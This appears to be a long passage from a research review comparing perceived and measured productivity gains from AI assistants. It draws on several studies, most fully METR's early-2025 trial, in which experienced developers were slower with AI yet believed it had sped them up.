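*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts with recorded times on 24 small tasks, such as simple sums and naming Olympic medallists. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned people in another group to do the tasks with or without the chatbot.

| | Without AI | With AI | Speedup factor |
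|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 2.29 |
| Recorded time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 1.09 |

People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds, but it saved only 7.5, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easier version of each task, people took longer with AI (70.2 seconds) than without it (60.2 seconds). Across all the tasks, prompting alone took an average of 48.7 seconds, longer than the forecasters had predicted for the whole task, even though people pasted in the instructions unchanged for 41% of their prompts.

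Nearly all the error was in the predictions for AI. Participants' forecasts for unaided work were close to the recorded times, so they were not bad at judging durations in general. The tendency to overestimate very short tasks can't explain the error either, because it should have made the forecasts for AI too long, and they were half the recorded times. Participants also expected less help from a person than from AI, predicting that another participant would save them about 11 seconds.

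AI reduced people's ratings of mental effort by 26%, from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale, but reduced their time by only 8%. Anyone who judged speed by effort under those conditions would overestimate how much time AI saved. Yu and colleagues did not test whether people judge speed this way, though it is a plausible explanation. They did test what people expected from AI-assisted work, and those expectations were far too high. However, the forecasters had not just done the tasks, so they may have been further off than people reporting on work they had finished. The research on mental load and remembered durations described above did not involve AI, so applying it to prompting and reviewing is conjecture.

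The tasks were also very short. When a job takes a minute and a half, writing the prompt uses up most of the time the tool could save, which would not be true of a job that takes a day. We therefore can't infer much about programming from the size of the error.

### Scores on law-school admission problems

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) examines whether people know how well they perform with AI. In the first study, 246 people in the United States worked on 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT-4o on the same screen. They had to send it at least one prompt per problem. Before and after the test, they estimated how many problems they would get right with AI and without it.

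Participants using ChatGPT solved 12.98 problems on average. An earlier sample of 3,543 people averaged 9.45 on the same problems unaided, so ChatGPT apparently helped participants solve about three and a half more. It could have helped more, since ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65. Afterwards, participants believed they had solved 16.50 on average.

Participants greatly overestimated their scores, but that alone doesn't show that they overestimated the uplift from AI. They also thought they would have solved 11.61 problems without AI, about two more than the earlier sample had solved. Their estimates imply that AI raised their scores by a factor of 1.42, close to the 1.37 given by comparison with the earlier sample. The gap looks bigger when counted in problems, with a perceived gain of 4.89 and a measured gain of 3.53.

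In the second study, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group and offered payment for accurate estimates. They analysed data from 245 people who used ChatGPT and 207 who worked alone.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, problems solved | 9.45 (earlier sample) | 12.98 | 3.53 |
| Study 1, participants' estimates | 11.61 (imagined) | 16.50 | 4.89 |
| Study 2, problems solved | 9.71 | 13.31 | 3.60 |
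| Study 2, participants' estimates | 13.62 | 17.13 | 3.51 |

In the second study, people without AI overestimated their scores by 3.9 problems and people with AI by 3.8, so AI neither improved nor noticeably worsened their self-assessment. The first study had suggested that AI made it worse, since the bias there was about twice as large as in the earlier sample. The second study is the better test because both groups came from the same recruitment and had the same incentive. Both groups were also equally poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a right and a wrong answer picked at random from the same person, the right one had the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without it, compared with 50% for guessing.

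Participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, so technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The relationship was weaker for practical skill with AI and for the ability to appraise it critically. These measures of AI literacy were also self-reported, and people who rate themselves generously on one question may do so on others. The results are a reason not to assume that experts answer surveys more accurately, but they aren't evidence that training people in AI would make them worse judges of their work.

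Participants' estimates of their scores barely changed after they solved the problems. Before starting, they expected to get 15.96 right with AI and 11.64 without it, and afterwards they estimated 16.50 and 11.61. They seem to have largely repeated their earlier beliefs, which would be easy for the many who described pasting the problems into ChatGPT and accepting its answers. If survey respondents do the same, an inflated expectation like the one Yu and colleagues measured could persist through weeks of work with the tool.

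### Whether experience corrects the estimate

In a third study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with a chatbot or alone, then let them choose how to do two easy ones. The people who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less inclined to agree that the tasks were faster to do alone. Yu and colleagues conclude that using AI had made people's beliefs about it less accurate. But the difference could equally have come from the people who worked alone, because they had just learned how quickly they could do such tasks.

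Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found contrary evidence in an experiment with 211 undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose who could use AI. Everyone then took a test without it, and another a week later. Access to AI raised scores by 7.2 percentage points on the first test and 3.9 on the second.

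At the end, the students who had been allowed to use AI estimated how much it had changed their test scores, and the others estimated how much it would have changed theirs. Both groups expected AI to help. Those who had not been allowed to use it overestimated the gain, while the estimates of those who had were close to the measured effect on average. METR knew of no trial but its own that had both self-reported and measured uplift. Contractor and Reyes also have both, though for learning instead of speed.

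Good averages can hide large errors in individual answers, and about 30% of the students who could use AI didn't. Still, the contrast between the groups matters for any survey that mixes regular users with people who have barely tried a tool. The AI group may have done so well because they had sat two tests without help and had felt for themselves how much they knew. The people who started with AI in Yu and colleagues' third study had no chance to see how they would have done alone, and a programmer who uses AI for everything doesn't get that chance either.

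People sometimes underestimate their scores, too. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted their results on a final test of six problems. Every group underestimated its results, by 0.93 problems for those who had worked without AI and 0.53 for those who had used an ordinary AI assistant. The groups did not differ significantly. Fernandes and colleagues' second study also found errors similar in size with and without AI, but its participants overestimated their scores.

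*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices were substantially overconfident whether or not they had a language model, but that confidence matched scores slightly better among those who had one. The model may have raised their scores closer to their level of confidence without making them better at judging their own performance.

How people use a model can also affect how accurately they judge their own understanding. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared three ways for students to work with a model. Students judged their understanding most accurately in a mode built around explanations to their future selves, which was also more demanding, but guided hints produced the largest learning gains.

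## Coding-assistant studies that recorded both opinion and output

Programmers were among the first to use language models at work every day, and since 2022 researchers have collected both their opinions of the tools and records of their output. Most of the early studies tested GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 ran on OpenAI's Codex model and suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed. It couldn't run a program or carry out a task on its own, as coding agents do now, so the size of its effect is only of historical interest. How well opinion matched output is still relevant, partly because programmers in an early controlled trial seem to have underestimated the tool.

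### An estimate below the measurement

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, describe a trial from May and June 2022. They recruited 95 freelancers through Upwork, an online job marketplace, to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Pay ranged from $20 to $160, depending on speed. They randomly chose 45 participants to use Copilot. The other 50 could use anything else, including web searches. The researchers timed each participant from receiving a copy of the project until the code first passed all 12 automated tests.

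Thirty-five people in each group completed the task and the exit survey. The group with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the group without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The survey asked Copilot users how much faster it had made them, and their average answer was 35%, which Peng and colleagues call an underestimate.

They compare the two percentages directly, although participants may have meant either less time or more output per hour. The answer falls below the measurement on either reading:

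| | Reduction in time | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 55.8% | 2.26 |
| Estimated, if participants meant 35% less time | 35% | 1.54 |
| Estimated, if participants meant 35% more output per hour | 26% | 1.35 |

The underestimate is less certain than the averages suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved is 21% to 89%, which includes both readings of the answer, so a larger trial might have found that the participants were right. Peng and colleagues also measured elapsed time, which would include any breaks. Four people, all working without Copilot, took more than five hours, but the overall result holds when the researchers exclude them.

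If the participants did underestimate their time savings, they most likely misjudged how long the job would have taken by hand. Someone who finished in 71 minutes and thought she had saved 35% of the time was assuming the job would take 109 minutes unaided, but the people who worked unaided needed 161 minutes. The job advertisement may have encouraged the mistake by giving the maximum expected time as around one hour. The mistake also fits the general tendency to underestimate how long familiar tasks take.

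The people without Copilot watched a one-minute video demonstration and then estimated how much it would have saved them. Their average estimate was also 35%, so using the tool seems to have led to about the same estimate as watching a short video. Those who had used Copilot did value it more. When the researchers asked for the highest monthly price at which participants would want to hear about its release, the average was $27.25 among those who had used it and $16.91 among the rest.

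The developers in METR's early-2025 trial made the opposite error, overestimating how much AI helped them. Both errors could occur if people answer mainly from a general belief that AI makes them somewhat faster. They would then underestimate a large speedup, and overestimate their speed when the speedup is small or AI slows them down. Two trials can't establish this explanation, but they do show that subtracting a fixed amount from every self-report wouldn't correct both errors.

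### Liking Copilot without finishing sooner

Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, tested Copilot on 24 people, nearly all of them university students. Each participant did one Python task with Copilot and another with IntelliSense, an older tool that completes one word or symbol at a time. Each task had a 20-minute limit and involved editing a data file, collecting the links from a web page, or plotting a graph.

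Nineteen participants preferred Copilot and 23 found it more helpful. On average, they rated the helpfulness of its code at 6.16 out of 7, compared with 4.45 for IntelliSense. But they completed tasks only about a minute faster with Copilot (9:18 compared with 10:23), a difference that could easily be due to chance. These averages leave out the five tasks they failed to finish with Copilot and the two they failed to finish with IntelliSense. Counting each of those as 20 minutes would remove nearly all of Copilot's lead.

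The session recordings help explain the small difference. Three of the five failures with Copilot began with incorrect code that participants spent a long time trying to repair. One participant accepted a regular expression for extracting links, a method that is very hard to get right, and was still trying to fix it when time ran out. Vaithilingam and colleagues counted eight instances of over-reliance, including a participant who accepted code with the remark "I'll figure it out later". These are commission errors like those the pilots made, and the recorded times include the time lost to them.

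The researchers never asked participants how many minutes Copilot had saved, so these results don't measure a perception gap. People can prefer a tool for reasons other than speed, and these participants valued having a starting point and not having to search the web. Only ten said they felt more confident in Copilot's code than in IntelliSense's suggestions. With 24 people, the experiment also couldn't rule out a real saving of three or four minutes on a ten-minute task.

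*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) compared opinion with output at a large software company. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned engineers with little or no experience of Copilot to work with or without it for three weeks. Engineers who already used it formed a third group. The researchers collected 1,235 daily diaries, repeated a survey of beliefs at the end, and compared activity logs from the trial with logs from the six weeks before it. The comparison of beliefs covers 106 people, of whom 35 were new users and 29 worked without Copilot.

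The new users came to like AI coding tools more, and their average rating rose from 2.72 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. They also found the tools more useful (2.93 to 3.51) but did not trust them more. The logs showed no significant effect on the amount of code changed, the number of pull requests or the time spent in the development environment.

The trial is weak evidence that the engineers were mistaken. The researchers calculated that it had only a 6% chance of detecting an effect on code changes. Many engineers had little coding to do in those weeks. A quarter of the group assigned to Copilot never used AI tools, and a quarter of the group told to avoid them tried them anyway. The logs would also miss some of the uses recorded in the diaries, such as asking the tool a question instead of searching the web.

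Butler and colleagues also sorted 99 written answers into 129 coded comments, 84% of which were positive. They state that 84% of participants reported positive changes in how they worked, but a single answer could contribute several comments, so the figure is a share of comments, not of participants.

Opinion and output agreed somewhat better in *How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?* (2024), which used screen recordings, code evaluation and personalised interviews. Participants generally felt more productive with AI assistants and also worked faster, although experienced participants sometimes took longer.

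### What people mean when they feel productive

Companies can easily record how often programmers accept AI suggestions, so it would be useful to know whether this predicts how productive they feel. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 replies to usage data. The survey asked users whether they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers into one score.

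The best single predictor of the felt productivity score was the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that a user accepted. The correlation was only 0.24, so the acceptance rate accounted for about 6% of the variation in the score. The share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged ten minutes later had no correlation with the score.

Ziegler and colleagues propose that a suggestion can be valuable as a template even if the programmer soon rewrites it. That is plausible, but programmers would give the same answers if they remembered the pleasant moment when a suggestion appeared and forgot the later repairs. The data can't separate the two explanations because the researchers had no record of how long any task took. The researchers also warn that perceived productivity may not match actual productivity.

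Survey findings about a coding assistant can depend heavily on which question developers are asked. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers about Copilot from nearly 3,000 developers at the bank BNY Mellon. Eighty-six percent were satisfied or very satisfied with it, yet about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week, or under 2.5% of a 40-hour week. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied even though they said they saved half an hour or less, while more than 100 who said they saved over two hours were neutral or dissatisfied.

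The researchers couldn't obtain reliable usage data for all the engineers, so the estimates of time saved may also be wrong. The answer options for the question about time saved ran from "No time savings" to "2+ hours per week". Developers couldn't report that Copilot had slowed them down, and the top option didn't distinguish between saving two hours a week and saving ten.

Chen and colleagues then interviewed 11 developers and managers about what productivity with AI means to them. They grouped the answers into six factors:

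- whether developers can solve problems without asking colleagues or searching elsewhere
- how much frustration and mental effort the work involves
- how quickly and how well they complete tasks
- how easily others can review their code
- whether their technical expertise grows
- whether they feel that the code is their own

Developers may consider more than speed when they judge their own productivity. A developer who says that AI makes her more productive may mean that she gets stuck less often, and she may be right even if her tasks take as long as before. Another may finish sooner but hesitate to call himself more productive because he is learning less. Both answers would look wrong if they were compared only with task times.

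The interviewees also reported very different gains depending on the task. One said generating tests, which could once have taken a day, now took an hour. Another said work on existing code is 70 to 80% reading and 10 to 20% writing. If writing takes 20% of the time, an assistant that wrote the code instantly would make the job only 1.25 times faster. Respondents will therefore report a much larger gain if they are thinking of generating tests than if they are thinking of working on existing code.

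Survey results also depend on who answers. For *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Looi surveyed 147 developers in late 2025 through his own email and social media contacts. Sixty percent reported saving more than three hours on coding. Those who used AI more often reported larger gains, which could mean that frequent use helps or that people who already think highly of AI use it more. Because the survey recorded no output, we cannot tell which explanation is right.

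### Perceived and measured results across the literature

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants published since 2023. From the 27 papers that explicitly examined productivity, they coded 167 results as positive, neutral, negative or mixed. They then compared results based on people's perceptions with results based on objective measures, and separately compared results by how the papers reported them:

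| | Results | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 90 | 71.1% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Objective | 77 | 54.5% | 29.9% | 14.3% | 1.3% |
| Described as a tendency | 54 | 81.5% | 5.6% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Reported as shares of answers | 37 | 56.8% | 29.7% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Tested statistically | 76 | 53.9% | 31.6% | 13.2% | 1.3% |

Perceived results were positive more often than objective results and negative about half as often. The differences are statistically significant, but Wittig and colleagues call their tests exploratory because many papers contributed several results, and results from the same paper are not independent.

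The table supports the view that developers' opinions are more favorable than measurements, but it doesn't show by how much. It records only the direction of each result, so a 2% gain and a 50% gain both count as positive. Part of the pattern also comes from how the reviewers classified results. They counted a statistically tested result as positive or negative only if it was significant, but when a paper only described a tendency, they accepted the description. Under these rules, Copilot's one-minute lead in Vaithilingam and colleagues' experiment would count as neutral, but it would have counted as positive if the researchers had reported only that participants tended to finish sooner with Copilot.

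The wording of survey questions can also make opinions of AI tools look more favorable than they are. As Wittig and colleagues point out, someone who disagrees that an AI tool improves her productivity may mean that it makes no difference or that it reduces it. Researchers who count such answers as neutral will find few negative perceptions, even if the tool slows many people down.

However, five of the eight results in which developers assessed the AI tool itself were negative, mostly because of inaccurate or invented answers. People evidently reported gains despite disliking the errors, so complaints about a tool don't show that its users have accounted for the time they lost to its errors.

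In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) compare the effect sizes claimed in studies from 2022 to 2026. They find that the largest gains are self-reported or reported by companies that sell AI tools, and the smallest come from independent measurements, with the extremes about 70 percentage points apart. They add that the 55% figure from Peng and colleagues' trial is the most often repeated number in the literature they reviewed, and that studies of broader populations have found smaller effects.

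In their review, Michels and colleagues argue that newer models don't explain the divergence. They compare the 50% gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2025 with the 19% slowdown in METR's trial, which used models of similar age, and conclude that the results differ "by measurement method alone".

The two sources also involved different people working on different code, so that conclusion doesn't follow. The developers in METR's trial estimated afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. If we take the percentages at face value, about 30 of the 69 points are the difference between the two groups' self-reports. Only the remaining 39 or so are the difference between what METR's developers estimated and what researchers measured for them.

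### Why the spread is not a measure of bias

Measured results differ from one another about as much as survey results differ from experimental ones. Peng and colleagues measured a 56% reduction in completion time and METR measured a 19% increase, a difference of about 75 percentage points with no self-reports involved. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment, falls in between. It combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with 4,867 developers in total, and found that access to an AI assistant increased completed tasks by 26%. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a randomized trial at a large company in which developers with AI were about 21% faster.

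Differences between the tools explain some of the disagreement, but progress in AI can't be the main explanation, because the worse result came with the newer tools. Peng and colleagues tested a completion tool from 2022, while METR's developers could use chat models released in late 2024 and early 2025. The tasks differed more. The developers in Peng's study wrote a small program from scratch, with tests to show when it was finished, while METR's changed large projects that they knew well. Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI speeds up work on new code and helps less, or even does harm, on mature code. They found no study designed to test this.

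Experience also matters, though its effect is unsettled. Peng and colleagues estimated larger gains for less experienced programmers. A review by Wittig and colleagues found the same tendency in several papers, but results for senior developers ranged from gains to losses. The review identified 44 factors that might affect a result, but the median paper discussed only one, and 21 appeared only in the paper on METR's early-2025 trial.

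Surveys are also subject to selection bias. Before the trial in *Dear Diary* began, 86% of engineers who had used Copilot considered AI coding tools useful, compared with 44% of those who had not. Trying the tool may have persuaded some of them, but people also tend to stop using tools they find useless. A survey of current users can therefore show a larger average gain than an experiment that assigns the tool at random, even if every survey answer is accurate.

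Finally, the studies measure different outcomes. Cui and colleagues' 26% is an increase in the number of completed tasks, which developers can also raise by splitting their work into smaller pieces or working longer. Michels and colleagues cite data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which analyses software teams' activity. Completed tasks rose by about 34%, while code review time rose by 441%. A programmer in such a team could truthfully report finishing more work while a colleague who reviews it reports that his own work has slowed down. A survey of only the programmers would find a gain, even though an experiment that timed the work until it passed review might find none.

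## METR's early-2025 trial: developers slower but convinced they were faster

In the first half of 2025, METR paid 16 experienced programmers to do their usual work, with AI on some tasks and without it on others. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had reduced the time they took by 20%. According to the times they had logged, AI had increased it by 19%.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) designed the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* to avoid two weaknesses of earlier ones. Some earlier experiments used small invented tasks, like the web server in Peng and colleagues' trial, which reveal little about work on a large existing program. Others followed real work but counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise without anyone getting more done. The developers in METR's trial did real work and defined each task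 before anyone knew whether they could use AI for it.

### How the trial worked

The developers were regular contributors to open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

The developers listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where they could. They estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

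On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat window and an agent that can edit files and run commands. They used it mainly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time. METR provided subscriptions and a short training session. On the other tasks, developers could use search engines but no generative AI.

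Developers logged their working time on each task in two parts: the time until they submitted the code for review, and the time they spent on changes the reviewer requested. The measured slowdown therefore also depends on self-reports, but developers reported their time task by task, and most of them recorded their screens. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by logged time.

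Because the tasks varied so much in length, a simple comparison of averages would be noisy. Becker and colleagues reduced the noise by taking into account how long developers had expected each task to take without AI:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time the task took, F is the forecast of how long it would take without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. The last term, ε, is the variation that the other terms don't explain. Allowing AI changed the time by a proportion of e^β − 1, which came to 0.19, a 19% increase.

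Developers made these forecasts before the coin flip, so their forecasting habits can't bias the result. A developer who always underestimates by half will do so for both kinds of task. Before adjustment for the forecasts, the tasks with AI took 34% longer on average. By chance, they were also slightly harder, since developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other tasks. Dividing out that difference reduces the 34% to about 22%, close to the regression's figure.

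### The size of the gap

METR (2026) later reported a 95% confidence interval for the slowdown of 2% to 39% more time. Becker and colleagues had asked the developers, 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, including some at leading AI companies, to predict the effect, and no group's average prediction came close. The economists and machine-learning specialists read a detailed description of the trial and could earn $50 or more for an accurate prediction.

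| | Change in time with AI | Time with AI ÷ time without | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 0.61 | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning specialists' prediction | −38% | 0.62 | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% | 0.76 | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 1.19 | 0.84 |

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. At the rates found in the trial, it would take developers 119 minutes with AI, but they would believe afterwards that it had taken 80. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI, relative to their speed without it, by a factor of about 1.5 (119/80).

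The developers judged reasonably well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times on tasks without AI and 0.64 on tasks with it. They also had some idea of which tasks AI would help with most. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest savings, a third or more, and the slowdown grew steadily as the forecast saving shrank. But they overestimated the savings across nearly the whole range. A survey might therefore get better answers by asking which kinds of work AI helps with most than by asking how much it helps.

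### One answer per person

The 20% figure comes from a single exit survey question, in which developers estimated how much AI had decreased or increased the time they took to complete the issues in the experiment (entries on a project's list of things to fix or add). They answered with one number: 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if half as fast, and 1 if it had made no difference. Becker and colleagues averaged the answers, giving more weight to developers who had completed more issues.

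Each developer gave one overall recollection of work spread over weeks or months. The exit interviews were held between one day and about six weeks after the last task. *Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025) says the developers estimated after each task how much time they had saved, but the published survey contains only the overall question. The earlier forecast of 24% does come from separate estimates for every task. The forecast and the later recollection are close, which suggests that the format of the question mattered little, though the developers might have been more accurate if they had given an estimate straight after each task.

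Two details slightly affect the size of the gap. Becker and colleagues don't say whether they converted the answers into times before averaging them. If half the answers were 1 and half were 1.5, the average factor would be 1.25, which corresponds to 20% less time, but the average saving would be only about 17%. The other detail could widen the gap. Developers estimated the effect of using AI, while the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use it. They used no AI in 16% of the recorded tasks that allowed it, so the slowdown on tasks where they did use it may have been larger than 19%.

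The two estimates are also surprisingly close given that the developers had worked both with the tool and without it, which seemed to help the students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment. But a developer in METR's trial never did the same task twice. She completed about eight tasks with AI and seven without, and some took many times as long as others. Even if she had checked her time log, she would have struggled to detect a difference of a fifth, so her experience gave her little reason to abandon her initial belief.

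### Where the time went

METR had people label what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. After excluding faulty recordings and those that didn't match the logged times, METR analysed 74 tasks, 44 of which allowed AI. On those 44, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information than on the other 30. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They were also idle somewhat more.

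These shares cast doubt on one possible explanation of the perception gap, that people forget the time they spend waiting for AI. Of a 119-minute task, 4% is only about five minutes. If a developer also forgot all the reviewing and cleaning up, she would still remember about 104 minutes, more than the 100 the task takes without AI. To remember only 80 minutes, she would have to forget a third of the work. More likely, developers also overestimated how long the tasks would have taken by hand. If they remembered the 119 minutes correctly, they must have thought the task would take about 149 minutes without AI.

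The labelled recordings may not be typical, because the labellers started with the shorter ones. Newman reports that the analysis omits many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns. On those tasks, developers may have spent more time waiting and reviewing.

The AI's low reliability seems to account for much of the lost time. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and they often read, tested or edited a suggestion before rejecting it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve a problem, then reverted all the changes and wrote the code himself. All the developers reported having to modify the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

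Matthew Pickering, a participant who works on software for the programming language Haskell, described the same problem before he knew the results. In an article that he and his colleague Sam Derbyshire published through their company, Well-Typed (2025), he wrote that the biggest waste of time was plausible code based on the wrong idea. He found it tempting to repair such code, even though its design was usually wrong. He still found AI very useful overall and planned to keep using it. Derbyshire was more negative, mainly because he feared that programmers would stop thinking deeply about their designs. Neither estimated the total time saved, but Pickering's account shows that someone can notice the wasted hours and still think well of the tool.

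### Overuse, with little sign of blind trust

Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown. They found evidence for five, unclear evidence for ten, and evidence against six. The five likely contributors are the developers' over-optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the unreliability of AI output, and project knowledge that the models lacked because nobody had written it down. Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

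The developers' over-optimism matters because they were free not to use AI. If they had recognised when it was slowing them down, and had wanted to finish quickly, they could have stopped using it and been no slower than usual. Becker and colleagues suggest that developers used AI too much because they believed it was helping, which would be overreliance.

The trial provides good evidence that developers were over-optimistic, but that their optimism caused the slowdown is an inference. The researchers did not vary developers' expectations to test whether more sceptical developers would use AI less and finish sooner. Some developers may also have overused AI because they were in an experiment. According to Newman, developers who said they had used AI as they normally would account for only 70 of the 246 tasks, while those who had experimented with it account for 119 and those who had used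 it as much as possible for 57. The normal users were slowed down less than the others but were still no faster with AI, and Becker and colleagues consider the effect of overuse unclear.

Accounts of the instructions also differ. Becker and colleagues write that developers could use as much or as little AI as they found helpful. Pickering recalls that he and Derbyshire were "encouraged to use the AI as much as possible", so he usually started by giving the model a link to the issue. Quentin Anthony, who works on software for training AI models, told Engineering Enablement's *Unpacking METR's findings* that he had used AI about as much as on any other day.

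The trial produced much less evidence of automation bias. Developers rejected most of the AI-generated code, and three quarters of them reported reading every line of it. After review, they spent an average of 15 more minutes working on each task done with AI and nine on each task done without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues saw no obvious difference in the quality of the submitted code. The trial didn't follow the code after reviewers accepted it, so it would have missed any errors that surfaced later. But on the available evidence, the developers used AI too often and checked its work carefully.

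Some developers may have preferred to work more slowly if the work was easier. One said that tasks with AI felt like less effort, while another noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. But a developer who knowingly chose slower, easier work would have no reason to report that AI had saved time, so this preference can't explain the perception gap unless developers mistook ease for speed.

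Anthony thinks people do make this mistake. In an interview with Engineering Enablement, a newsletter on developer productivity, he said AI is so enjoyable to use that developers overlook how long they spend with it. He also described a sunk-cost problem in which a developer who has spent half an hour on failed prompts would rather try for another half hour than admit the first was wasted. Anthony's own tasks went faster with AI, and he was explaining a result he already knew and that had astonished him, so his account is a hypothesis about the other participants.

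### Objections to the slowdown

The sample was only sixteen developers, one of whom completed 28 tasks and another only two. Twelve were slower with AI and four were faster, including Anthony, who cut his time by 38%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). The main confidence interval treats the developers as fixed and measures how much the result depends on which tasks happened to allow AI. When Becker and colleagues also accounted for the possibility of recruiting different developers, one of their methods gave a somewhat wider interval. The main interval's lower limit was only a 2% slowdown, so a wider one could include no effect. The trial is reasonable evidence that these developers were slower with AI on average, but weak evidence about other developers.

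The most common objection is that the trial measured people learning a new tool, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Anthony partly agrees, recalling that some participants were slower because they didn't know how to use Cursor. Several findings count against this as the main explanation. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the others, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made no meaningful difference. Some participants also weren't new to AI. Anthony had used language models heavily since about 2021 or 2022, and Burckhardt writes in *Using AI in the development of stdlib* that he had access to OpenAI's models in 2020. The expert forecasters predicted a large time saving even though they had been told that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor.

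The trial can't rule out a benefit that takes longer to appear. Becker and colleagues found no improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor, but the one developer with more than 50 hours worked faster with AI. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told them that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including him reduces the estimated speedup for experienced users from about 25% to about zero, though two people are too few to settle the question.

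Developers also chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. If they did the tasks without AI first, while they were fresh, AI would look worse than it was. Nobody reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues didn't have the data to rule it out. They could check whether developers had abandoned difficult tasks when they couldn't use AI. Few tasks were left unfinished, and they were split almost evenly between those that prohibited AI (seven) and those that allowed it (six). Developers who finished all their tasks still took 21% longer when AI was allowed.

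Newman considers whether the developers worked extra hard without AI to outperform it. He would expect that extra effort to fade, but the slowdown didn't shrink during the trial. Hourly pay also gave the developers no reason to hurry. This would affect tasks with and without AI equally unless AI made it easier to lose focus, and developers were idle more often when they could use AI. If AI did make it easier to lose focus, it still made the tasks take longer, though the effect might be smaller for people with deadlines.

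Others point out that these developers knew their projects unusually well. Becker and colleagues agree, and found moderate evidence that the slowdown was greater on familiar kinds of task. Their developers gave examples of AI saving time on unfamiliar work. One had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes to a project, and thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Pickering had a similar experience with a fault in his project's automated testing setup. This objection limits how widely the result applies but doesn't cast doubt on the measurement. A programmer starting a new project or joining an unfamiliar one could well have saved time with the same tools.

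### Whether AI produced more work per task

Developers may have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the task, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Pickering was more willing to write documentation and release notes because the model could draft them. Such extra work would make the slowdown a misleading measure of productivity.

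Extra work on the tasks with AI could also explain some of the perception gap. A developer who has produced a fix, extra tests and full documentation may compare her time with how long all of that would have taken by hand. If the tasks with AI really involved 47% more work, the same output would have taken 147 minutes by hand instead of 100. Finishing it in 119 minutes would be a saving of 19%, almost exactly what the developers reported.

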